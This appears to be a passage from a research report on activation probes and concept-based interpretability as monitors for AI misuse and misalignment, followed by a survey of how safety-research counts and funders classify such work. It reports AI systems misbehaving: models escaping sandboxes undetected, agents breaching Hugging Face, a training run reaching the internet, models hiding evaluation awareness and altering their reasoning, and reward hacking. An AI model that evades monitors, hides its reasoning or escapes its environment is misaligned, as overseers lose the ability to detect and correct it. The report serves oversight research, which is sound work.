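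However, this was an easy test. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached up to 0.987. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that in some middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among the activations for coding questions, so many simple methods would probably have detected it. They suspected that deliberately planting the deceptive behavior had made the signal so prominent. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not have such a clear signal, and they left open whether their probes would work on one.

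Planted behaviour also has reliable labels. The researchers knew which cue they had trained the model to respond to, so they knew which prompts the probe should flag.

### Deception without an answer key

Labels for deception are uncertain when researchers didn't deliberately induce it. A false statement may be a lie, a mistake, a guess or part of a story the user asked for. To label it as deceptive, researchers have to establish that the model represented the truth and gave a false answer anyway, which is much of what the probe is meant to detect. They can avoid this problem by telling a model to lie, as Tiwari and colleagues did, but the probe may then learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

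Wrong labels can make a probe look worse or better than it is. If a tenth of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect detector will seem 90% accurate. But if the errors follow a pattern, such as labelling every evasive answer as a lie, a probe trained on labels with the same pattern can learn it and get an excellent score.

Some results are encouraging. According to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 work on strategic deception showed that linear probes can reliably detect deception across diverse datasets. A probe that works across diverse datasets is less likely to have learned the quirks of one of them, but diverse data can't correct a mistake that all the labels share.

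Cheating may be easier to label than lying, because a model that copies an answer key or tampers with a test often leaves a record of it. Earning credit for a task by cheating is called reward hacking. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it.

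### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues chose a target that is easier to judge than deception. They trained probes to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, such as a request to a chatbot for medical or investment advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples in various tones, lengths and languages. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The team tested them on six datasets from other sources, including doctors' notes and chatbot conversations.

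The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about as good as monitors built from medium-sized language models that read the text of the conversations. The probes needed roughly a millionth as much computing, assuming that Llama was already running. The largest text monitors were more accurate. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best text monitor caught 55%.

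These figures probably overstate the performance of both kinds of monitor. GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, and the team discarded those it labelled ambiguous, which a monitor in real use can't do. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although people who checked some of the labels largely agreed with them.

The probes also reacted to individual words. One flagged a message from someone who had gone through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

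Labelled examples from the setting where a probe will be used can make it more accurate. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled conversations from the test sources improved their probes. With more, the probes outperformed the best text monitor given only instructions. The text monitors didn't get the same extra training, so this doesn't establish that probes learn better from new examples than text monitors do. Still, it suggests that developers who can label a little real traffic should train their probes on it.

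### Most alarms can be false

Half of the conversations in these tests were high-stakes. Dangerous behaviour in a deployed model is likely to be much rarer, and the rarer it is, the fewer of the alarms are real:

share of alarms that are real = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of conversations that contain the behaviour, t is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. For the best probe, t is 0.43 and f is 0.01. If p is 0.5, as in the tests, 98% of the conversations the monitor flags contain the behaviour.

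Now suppose that a deception probe performs equally well, and that a model deceives its user in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A million conversations then include 100 deceptions, of which the probe catches 43. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest conversations, or 9,999, so only about 1 alarm in 234 is real. A text monitor that catches 55% of deceptions at the same false alarm rate improves this only to 1 in 183, because it raises just as many false alarms.

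A second check helps a great deal. If a more careful reviewer confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 39 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so more than a quarter are real. This assumes the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe. The reviewer doesn't see the 57 deceptions the probe missed. To catch more of those, the developer has to lower the probe's threshold and pay for more reviews.

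### Probes in deployed systems

AI companies use this two-stage design, in which a low-compute probe runs first and a more compute-intensive text monitor runs second. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half harmless and half seeking help with biological weapons. The better probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the chatbot's size, with almost no extra computation. Placing one in front of the strongest classifier cut the computation needed for screening to less than a tenth without a significant loss of accuracy.

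Anthropic later used such a system on live traffic. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange. When the probe flags one, a text classifier reads both sides of the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. The United Nations University reports that the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges and that its score gets 55% of the weight in the final decision. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper, reports that the system uses one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a text classifier on every exchange.

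Anthropic's earlier text classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, and the new system adds about 1%. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past the system and found one high-risk vulnerability. These results are for the probe and the text classifier together, so they don't establish how well the probe would work alone.

Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell from ordinary security questions. Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini models that read the prompt. The last column of the table shows the average error on nine test sets, counting a false alarm on an everyday request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

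| Monitor | False alarms, short everyday prompts | False alarms, long everyday prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Redesigned probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading text | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.7% |
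| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The first probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averaged its scores over the whole prompt. A harmful request that takes up 90 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt has only one ten-thousandth of the weight in that average. Taking the highest point of a moving average, as Cunningham and colleagues had done, fixed this but caused many false alarms, because a long prompt contains more passages that could trigger the probe.

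The redesigned probe passes the activations through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so it is no longer a linear probe. It handled long prompts well after training only on short ones. Training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower weighted error than the redesigned probe, but at more than 10,000 times the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the other 8% to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. No monitor was best at everything. For example, the redesigned probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, about twice Flash's rate.

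Probes can also fail when people try to evade them, so McKenzie and colleagues advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

In all these systems, the probe's main advantage over a text monitor is that it uses less compute. An expert can usually read a request for help with a weapon and decide whether it is harmful, so a good enough text monitor could do the same job. Anthropic found that combining its probe with its text classifier helped because the two made different mistakes. But McKenzie and colleagues say it is still an open question whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations. This question matters much more when the danger comes from the model than from the user.

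### Watching the model instead of the user

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the monitoring it uses to look for misbehaviour by its own models. In later layers, a model reviews the monitored agent's recent work, another agent investigates suspicious cases, and a further automated investigation follows. People respond to serious alerts. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms.

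OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's article *OpenAI* explains that the company is still assessing whether its probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. In the calculation above, a 5% sample would include only about three of the 57 missed deceptions, so it is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss.

OpenAI sends some of its most important activity straight to the reviewer, bypassing the probes. This includes frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which its most advanced models learn from rewards, and internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex.

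This affects how much of OpenAI's success can be credited to the probes. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and the monitors detected it within 15 minutes. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models. If the model was in one of those reinforcement learning runs, as the pause suggests, the probes probably did not help detect it.

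OpenAI also replayed the behaviour of agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In the replay, OpenAI's current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence for monitoring in layers, but it doesn't show how much the probes contributed compared with the monitors that read text.

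### Why developers want evidence from inside

Text monitors have been the more accurate option so far, but newer models produce less for them to read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers typically use one AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this kind of review possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

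*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives some of the report's figures. Without writing down any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier had solved problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning has none to check in such cases.

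AISI also tested a monitor that checked only the models' actions. One of the models was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. It escaped the weakest simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

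OpenAI found a similar trend in its own tests. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to alter its written reasoning, it did so 60.9% of the time. Of two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. OpenAI is looking into other ways to monitor its models, including through their activations.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72%) and disclosed its awareness more often (11%). According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that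 models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Anthropic has therefore begun to look for evaluation awareness inside its models. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored whether the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. This had apparently happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

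The objection is a good one, because a judge's opinion that a reading is connected to a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment. Researchers could weaken the representation of being tested and see whether the model then behaves worse, but an evaluator who sees only text can't run such a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, and cites alignment tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that used steering (changing activations to shift a model's behaviour).

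None of this shows that probes would catch what text monitors now miss. Reasoning that a model doesn't write out must still pass through its activations, but someone has to find a direction in those activations that reveals it and check that the direction works on new tasks.

### What carried over from concept research

The method for finding a concept's direction carried over from image classifiers to language models. MacDiarmid and colleagues found their "dangerous" direction in Claude by subtracting average activations, which is how many researchers now compute CAVs. Mathematically, it is the same kind of object as a "striped" direction in an image classifier.

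However, the companies' work doesn't trace this method to CAVs. Kramár and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's 2016 probes, as do McKenzie and colleagues. MacDiarmid and colleagues refer to early linear probes for image models and to later work on representations in language models. The shared mathematics suggests that someone trained in CAV research could readily work on oversight, but it is poor evidence that CAV research led to today's monitors.

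The systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe don't use the rest of TCAV, since an alarm doesn't have to measure a concept's effect on the model's answer. Neither company describes a concept bottleneck, which would require changing the chatbot itself. Steering is closer to the older research on interventions, and it may matter more for misalignment than for misuse because researchers can use it to test whether an internal state changes what the model does.

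Like TCAV, probes cover only the concepts that somebody has thought to look for, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that developers who overlook a relevant concept risk a blind spot. OpenAI's random 5% sample may be more useful than another probe for catching misbehavior that nobody has imagined.

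## How have existing counts of safety research treated such work?

Few counts of safety research separate explainability from interpretability for oversight. Some put both in one category, while others cover only severe risks and so exclude most explainability work. The choice often depends on the available data, such as grant abstracts, citation networks or company websites.

### Five hundred NSF grants

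The Federation of American Scientists measured funding, so its study is the closest model for anyone classifying grants. Its analysts searched NSF's award database for grants from the computing directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, using broad terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". The search returned about 1,000 grants a year, and the analysts drew 100 at random from each year. Many of the search results weren't about AI, so the analysts excluded those from the sample and sorted the rest into six categories: capabilities, applications of AI in other fields, robustness and safety, fairness, privacy, and interpretability together with explainability.

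The joint category covered projects that help people understand how a model makes decisions, including methods for interpreting existing models and for training more interpretable ones. It could therefore include CAVs, probes and CBMs. The example given is a project to find which features of a résumé lead a ranking algorithm to score it highly. A job applicant, an employer or an auditor could use that finding, and the analysts didn't have to decide which of them it was for.

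The analysts could still have put some concept-based projects in other categories. The robustness and safety category included work on identifying risks and ways that models fail, which could include a deception probe. If a method improved performance and was also more interpretable, the analysts would have filed it under capabilities and treated interpretability as a secondary aim. The knee model of Koh and colleagues could fit that description, since it was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network.

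The joint category received 2% of the AI money, compared with about 6% for robustness. If its grants were of average size, it included at most ten of the 500 grants sampled over five years, and fewer once the non-AI grants are removed. Moving one or two borderline grants into or out of the category would noticeably change the estimate.

### Keywords, citations and two excluded clusters

Toner and Acharya counted papers for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers by which ones cite each other.

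They started with keywords, which for interpretability were "interpretab*", "explainab*" and "transparency" (the asterisk stands for any ending). They note that people sometimes call interpretability "explainability", and they treated the two as one subject in their search.

They then listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their safety keywords and at least half of the papers were about AI. After reading the titles of 20–30 papers in each, they kept 13, seven of which concerned interpretability. Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, estimated the share of relevant papers to within about ten percentage points, and discarded every cluster below 40%.

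| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Judged relevant | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques for making models more interpretable | 3,521 | 86% | Yes |
| Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% | Yes |
| Data visualisation and interactive tools, with some interpretability | 864 | 28% | No |
| Language processing, including how networks represent language | 548 | 16% | No |
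| Interaction between people and robots, including movements that people can predict | 539 | 16% | No |
| No coherent theme | 485 | 15% | No |
| Representations that match real-world concepts | 339 | 12% | No |

The language cluster is close to probing. Toner and Acharya describe it as a particularly unclear case because some of its papers examined how networks represent language, which helps people understand the models, while others tried to build better language systems. They found it hard to separate the two firmly and called their 16% especially tentative. Hewitt and Liang were studying how a network represents language when they tested whether ELMo's activations encode parts of speech. Much of the probing research of 2016–2019 would fit the cluster's description, although the brief doesn't list the cluster's papers.

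The cluster on real-world concepts consists mainly of research on "disentanglement", which means making separate parts of a network's internal representation correspond to separate properties of the world, such as an object's colour and size. CBMs are built with a similar aim, but people choose the concepts and supply the labels. Toner and Acharya accepted that disentangled representations are generally more interpretable. They hesitated over the purpose of the research rather than its technique, because interpretability often wasn't the main reason for doing it.

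The two exclusions made little difference to the total. Based on the estimated shares of relevant papers, the excluded clusters contained about 130 (88 on language and 41 on concepts), compared with about 4,200 in the two clusters that Toner and Acharya kept. Accepting every paper in both excluded clusters would have added 887, or about a fifth of the 4,200.

However, the exclusions affected what kind of work the count represents. A search for "explainab*" picks up a paper on explaining loan decisions to applicants, which has little to do with dangerous behaviour in advanced AI. The count could be missing most of the research on how language models represent what they read, which is much closer to today's deception probes.

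Using clusters to classify individual projects could also separate two similar probing papers because one cites linguists and the other cites interpretability researchers, so only one would count as safety research. No one can repeat the count exactly, because CSET updated its map in August 2021 and the original clusters no longer exist, though Toner and Acharya list the closest replacements.

They kept eight clusters across the three areas of safety, with 15,197 papers in total. The same map had over 1.9 million papers in clusters that were mostly about AI, so they concluded that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research.

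### A deliberately broad definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) worked with CSET staff on a definition of safety research that is "broad by design". It covers research focused on making sure AI systems work as intended in real-world conditions, with minimal adverse side effects. This normally includes AI explainability, bias, robustness, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems.

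The definition would count both an explanation for a loan applicant and a probe for deception. This avoids arguments about borderline projects, but the total then doesn't separate research for users from research for overseers. The definition also excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, which the Federation of American Scientists counted as trustworthy AI. Papers that present better benchmark results as their main achievement are less likely to qualify, which could exclude some papers on concept bottleneck models.

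CSET staff labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to predict those labels and kept the rules with at least 74% precision, meaning that at least 74% of the articles a rule picked out had the label it predicted. It used these rules to label a larger set, trained a classifier on that set and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database. The wording of an abstract therefore probably affects the result, even though the classifier does more than search for keywords.

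ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. ETO warns that the program used to identify these articles makes mistakes, and that people with a narrower idea of safety may have a different body of research in mind.

### Counts limited to severe risks

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) included only technical work on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. Using titles and abstracts, they assigned each to the one of nine categories that fit best. Two further categories, on interactions between AI systems and on controlling models that may be misaligned, had no papers.

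Explainability isn't one of the categories. It comes up as an incentive, since companies might invest in interpretability if regulators require AI decisions to be explainable.

Delaney and colleagues counted 19 papers (24%) on mechanistic interpretability, second only to work on improving human feedback (39%). They define mechanistic interpretability as developing tools to convert a model's weights into human concepts that describe its beliefs and reasoning. Although a deception probe could fit this definition, they put lie detection under "Honest AI", a separate category with only three papers. The interpretability figure therefore excludes lie detection, along with two other kinds of work in that category: representation engineering, which analyses and modifies a model's internal representations, and attempts to find out what a model knows but doesn't say.

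Their scope also excludes monitoring of deployed models. A study of probes that screen live conversations for misuse might therefore not count, although this is the best-supported use of probing in oversight.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, from the research company Arb Research, has a similarly narrow scope. It covers technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects, and organises about 800 links into a guide to the field. Its interpretability page, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, lists a combined 202 papers under 14 headings.

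Here "concept-based interpretability" means something closer to oversight than it did in the original TCAV paper. It has two headings, neither of which mentions explanations for users. "Monitoring concepts" (11 papers) covers work that finds directions for concepts such as refusal or deception and uses them to audit or monitor models. "Activation engineering" (15 papers) covers work that changes activations to steer a model's output.

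A deception probe could also go under "Lie and deception detectors" (11 papers), "Extracting latent knowledge" (9) or "Pragmatic interpretability" (3), which explicitly mentions probing. According to the page, the section "isn't very conceptually clean". Some entries in the review may also be unreliable. One commenter reported that three papers listed in another section had correct links but invented titles, apparently produced by a language model.

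### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The largest of the newer counts does separate explainability from safety. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It put each paper in one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on frontier systems and misalignment
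- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Under these definitions, a paper on detecting deception in a chatbot counts as safety research, but a paper on explaining a diagnosis to a doctor does not. The project calls the boundary "inherently fuzzy" and publishes the model's instructions and its reasoning for each paper, so others can check the borderline cases.

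The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety. It then assigned each one to a single subdomain out of 17, and interpretability was the largest with 657 papers (28%). Even within safety, the interpretability figure may omit some research on probes, because "Monitoring" (53 papers) and "Scheming & Deception" (34 papers) were separate subdomains.

The 4.2% is higher than ETO's 2% even though the definition is narrower, but the counts cover different years. From 2019 to 2023, the conferences accepted 22,661 papers, of which 215 (just under 1%) were classified as safety. Over a similar period, the narrower definition therefore gives about half of ETO's share. Some of the remaining difference may be because ETO covered a much wider range of publications than three selective conferences.

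Different categories can also produce different trends. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while research on attacking and constraining models grew. But *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022 and that interpretability overtook it in 2023.

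Both early figures may rest on very few papers. The conference count found only 26 safety papers in 2020, and the 55.9% share could come from as few as 34 papers (19 of 34). If the total was 34, reclassifying five papers would change the share by about 15 percentage points.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) also had a language model label papers from their titles and abstracts, but it used a joint category, "Interpretability and Transparency", for work that makes AI systems more understandable and accountable. Each paper could have only one of eight labels. A paper on a deception probe could fit either this category or the alignment one, but it would be counted only in the one the model chose.

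Two reviews by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention concept methods by name. The first, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It kept 383 papers after excluding those that didn't focus on AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied to only one field. The last rule could exclude a paper about a concept bottleneck model that only grades knee X-rays.

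They then chose two highly cited papers to represent each type of risk. For "lack of monitoring", they chose one on testing saliency maps and one on concept activation vectors, a method meant for non-experts.

In their 2026 comparison of ethics and safety research, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count both "Concept-based methods and steering" (69) and "Intrinsically interpretable model analysis" (40) under mechanistic interpretability. The second is the closest match for concept bottleneck models. Barez and colleagues exclude concept-based approaches from mechanistic interpretability, so totals for that category are comparable only if their authors agree on what it includes.

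The word "probing" is also unreliable. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* separates "Behavioral analysis & probing" from mechanistic interpretability, but defines the former as inferring latent concepts "from model responses and attributions". This definition doesn't require training a classifier on activations, so a linear probe might not belong in the category despite its name.

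### What funders ask for

A funder's call for proposals shows which purposes the funder had in mind, though it isn't a count of research. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. The funder was particularly concerned that AI systems might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, and it warned applicants that they might have to connect their projects to such risks.

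Seven of the areas come under "model transparency", and probes fit at least two of them. One of these, "activation monitoring", covers probes that catch harmful or misaligned behaviour while a model is running. In its detailed guidance, Coefficient Giving requires applicants to compare their probes with strong alternatives, such as a language model fine-tuned to do the same job. It prefers probes that detect something about the model's output, such as a false statement it is about to make, over probes that only classify its input. Coefficient Giving also wrote that, as far as it knew, such methods had not yet proved useful for realistic oversight. That statement is now out of date, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind use probes against misuse.

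"Finding feature representations" covers research on what a model represents internally. Applicants in this area may have to rule out "probe hallucination", in which a probe recovers a property that the model hasn't learned to represent. The guidance suggests using Hewitt and Liang's selectivity test to do so. A probe that detects attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, whether or not the model represents them as such, doesn't belong in this area but may qualify as activation monitoring. The same probe can therefore fall into different areas of the call, depending on what the applicant wants to learn from it.

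The nearest area for a CBM is "More transparent architectures", which covers language models designed to be much more interpretable than usual. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for these proposals and expected a model at least comparable to Pythia, a family of language models built for research. A project like Steerling-8B might qualify, but a knee-grading model wouldn't. CAVs could qualify under "Applications of white-box techniques" if researchers used them to steer a language model and compared the results with prompting or fine-tuning. A project that used CAVs to explain eye scans to doctors doesn't clearly fit any of the areas.

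The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a similar focus. *Our priority research areas* limits funding to projects that reduce safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems. *Interpretability*, the part of the agenda on model internals, begins with lie detection and recommends papers on linear probes as an introduction. AISI asks whether researchers can distinguish an intention to deceive from mere falsehood, whether several detectors work better than one probe, and whether detectors still work if a model is trained against them. It also wants better ways to intervene on internal representations, for example to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. None of the listed problems involves explaining a decision to a user.

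AISI's *The Alignment Project* offered grants of up to £1 million and is now closed to applications. AISI doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026 but plans more academic grants. AISI's *Grants* also describes the Challenge Fund, which awards £50,000 to £200,000 for general AI safety and security work and doesn't specify probes or concept methods. An Alignment Project grant is therefore good evidence of the funded work's purpose, but a classifier would have to look much more closely at work funded by the Challenge Fund.

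### Three projects sorted by eleven schemes

The table applies these schemes to three hypothetical projects. The CAV project would show eye doctors which signs of disease a retina-grading network relies on. The CBM project would build a knee X-ray grader whose concepts radiologists can correct, and the probe project would train linear probes to detect deception in a chatbot.

"Stated" means the scheme names the method and places it in that category. "Inferred" means the placement follows from the scheme's definitions, though its makers might disagree. Placements depend on a project's purpose as well as its method, so several schemes that exclude the CAV project for eye doctors would include one on deception in language models.

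| Scheme | CAV project for eye doctors | CBM project for radiologists | Probe project on deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Interpretability/explainability (inferred) | Interpretability/explainability, or capabilities (inferred) | Interpretability/explainability, or robustness/safety (inferred) |
| Toner and Acharya | Interpretability (inferred) | Interpretability, or excluded with disentanglement (inferred) | Interpretability, or excluded with language processing (inferred) |
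| ETO | Safety (inferred) | Safety (inferred) | Safety (inferred) |
| Delaney and colleagues | Out of scope (inferred) | Out of scope (inferred) | Honest AI (inferred) |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Out of scope (inferred) | Out of scope (inferred) | Lie and deception detectors (inferred) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI (inferred) | Truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI (inferred) | AI safety (inferred) |
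| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Interpretability and transparency (inferred) | Interpretability and transparency (inferred) | Interpretability and transparency, or alignment (inferred) |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 review | Lack of monitoring (stated for CAVs in general) | Lack of monitoring, or excluded as too specialised (inferred) | Lack of monitoring (inferred) |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 comparison | Mechanistic interpretability (stated for concept-based methods) | Mechanistic interpretability (inferred) | Mechanistic interpretability (inferred) |
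| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | No obvious area (inferred) | No obvious area (inferred) | Activation monitoring (stated) |
| AISI, Alignment Project | Out of scope (inferred) | Out of scope (inferred) | Interpretability, under lie detection (stated) |

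## By what test should a borderline grant be sorted?

Existing counts differ on concept research partly because they are based on different features of a project. A reviewer can sort a project by its method (does it read a model's internals?), its audience (who will see the result?), its aim (is it meant to prevent harm from advanced AI?) or its claim (will it show that a representation causes a behaviour?). These tests often give conflicting answers.

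### Five real grants and an invented one

The largest of the five real grants funds a research platform. NSF announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, on which researchers can run large open language models and examine their internal computations. According to the award abstract, which HigherGov reproduces, the project will provide a software library for "intervention code" that inspects and modifies those computations. The abstract mentions safety issues once, in a list with capabilities, limitations, robustness and effects on society. By August 2025, NSF had committed $6,191,643 of the money.

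Two contracts come from the explainable AI programme that DARPA launched in 2017. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme was meant to help people, especially soldiers, understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI "partners". Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million. Its project, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), was meant to show users why a machine learning system had reached a conclusion. The other contract helped to pay for *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, in which Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) matched single units of image networks to concepts such as "snow" and "tree". They credit the DARPA programme in their acknowledgements.

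The other two real grants are medical. Kayhan Batmanghelich of Boston University has a $499,997 grant, running until August 2030, from NSF's *CAREER* programme for early-career faculty. According to NSF's abstract, the work will produce more trustworthy and steerable models, tested on breast cancer and chronic lung disease. NSF award 2538206 would build concepts into models that handle both pictures and text, so that the models give reasons people can understand. It describes medical data as a particularly good use for the method.

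None of these five projects is designed to catch an advanced model misbehaving, so the sixth abstract is invented: "We will train linear probes to detect when a language-model agent makes a statement that it internally represents as false. We will test the probes on new tasks and new models, and measure how many deceptive statements they catch while flagging at most 1% of honest ones."

### Method: does the work read internals?

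Sorting by method has a practical advantage because abstracts usually describe the technique. Two people who read "we train probes on hidden activations" will rarely disagree about whether the project involves internals, and neither has to guess at anyone's motives. Oversight interpretability also requires reading internals by definition, so a classifier can rule out any project that doesn't read them.

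NIH's *XAI-TRUST*, a University of Washington project on explaining clinical AI, received $447,621 in fiscal year 2024. Its abstract begins with feature attributions, the kind of scores that saliency maps display. A project that stopped at attributions could help a doctor, but this test would exclude it because it would not examine how the model represents the disease.

However, the test hardly distinguishes between projects that use CAVs, CBMs or probes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) covers all three techniques in one framework. The paper defines a "unit" as anything that converts a network's input into a single number, so a unit can be one neuron or a direction in activation space. Its examples of research on such directions include TCAV, CBMs, linear probes and steering. The framework is useful for comparing techniques, but not for determining a grant's purpose.

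### Audience: who will see the result?

Meeting the needs of different readers takes different research. Krutský, Němeček and Peleška (2025), in *RAI at KU Leuven*, propose judging explanation methods on five qualities. Two of these are how well the people affected by a decision understand the explanation and how well auditors understand it. (The other three are how accurately the explanation represents the model, whether it helps to fix undesired behaviour, and whether it works on the largest models.)

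The audience also affects how a project spends its money. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that the programme was aimed at end users who depend on an AI system's recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which leads to follow. DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" partly to reflect this. The planned evaluations had people do a task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary system that couldn't explain itself. A team that has to recruit people for such experiments is doing different work from one that measures how often a probe raises false alarms.

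The test fails when a project has two audiences. Boston University's *CAREER Award for AI Intermediary* (2025) describes Batmanghelich's project as producing guidance on how medical AI systems work internally, "suitable for both developers and clinicians". If developers count as overseers, half of this project would be classified as oversight interpretability, even though it concerns breast cancer prediction rather than dangerous behaviour by advanced AI.

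Users can also be overseers. In one of DARPA's test problems, an operator directs autonomous vehicles, reviews explanations of what they did on a mission and decides what to delegate to them next. Auditors can belong to either category, since one might check a hiring program for bias while another checks a frontier model for deception.

Some projects have no obvious audience. An alarm from the hypothetical deception probe might go straight to another program. The immediate users of the National Deep Inference Fabric are researchers, who could use it to study anything from grammar to sabotage.

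### Aim: is it meant to prevent harm from advanced AI?

Sorting by aim comes closest to the definitions of explainability and oversight interpretability, because both depend on purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the most developed defence of this approach in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

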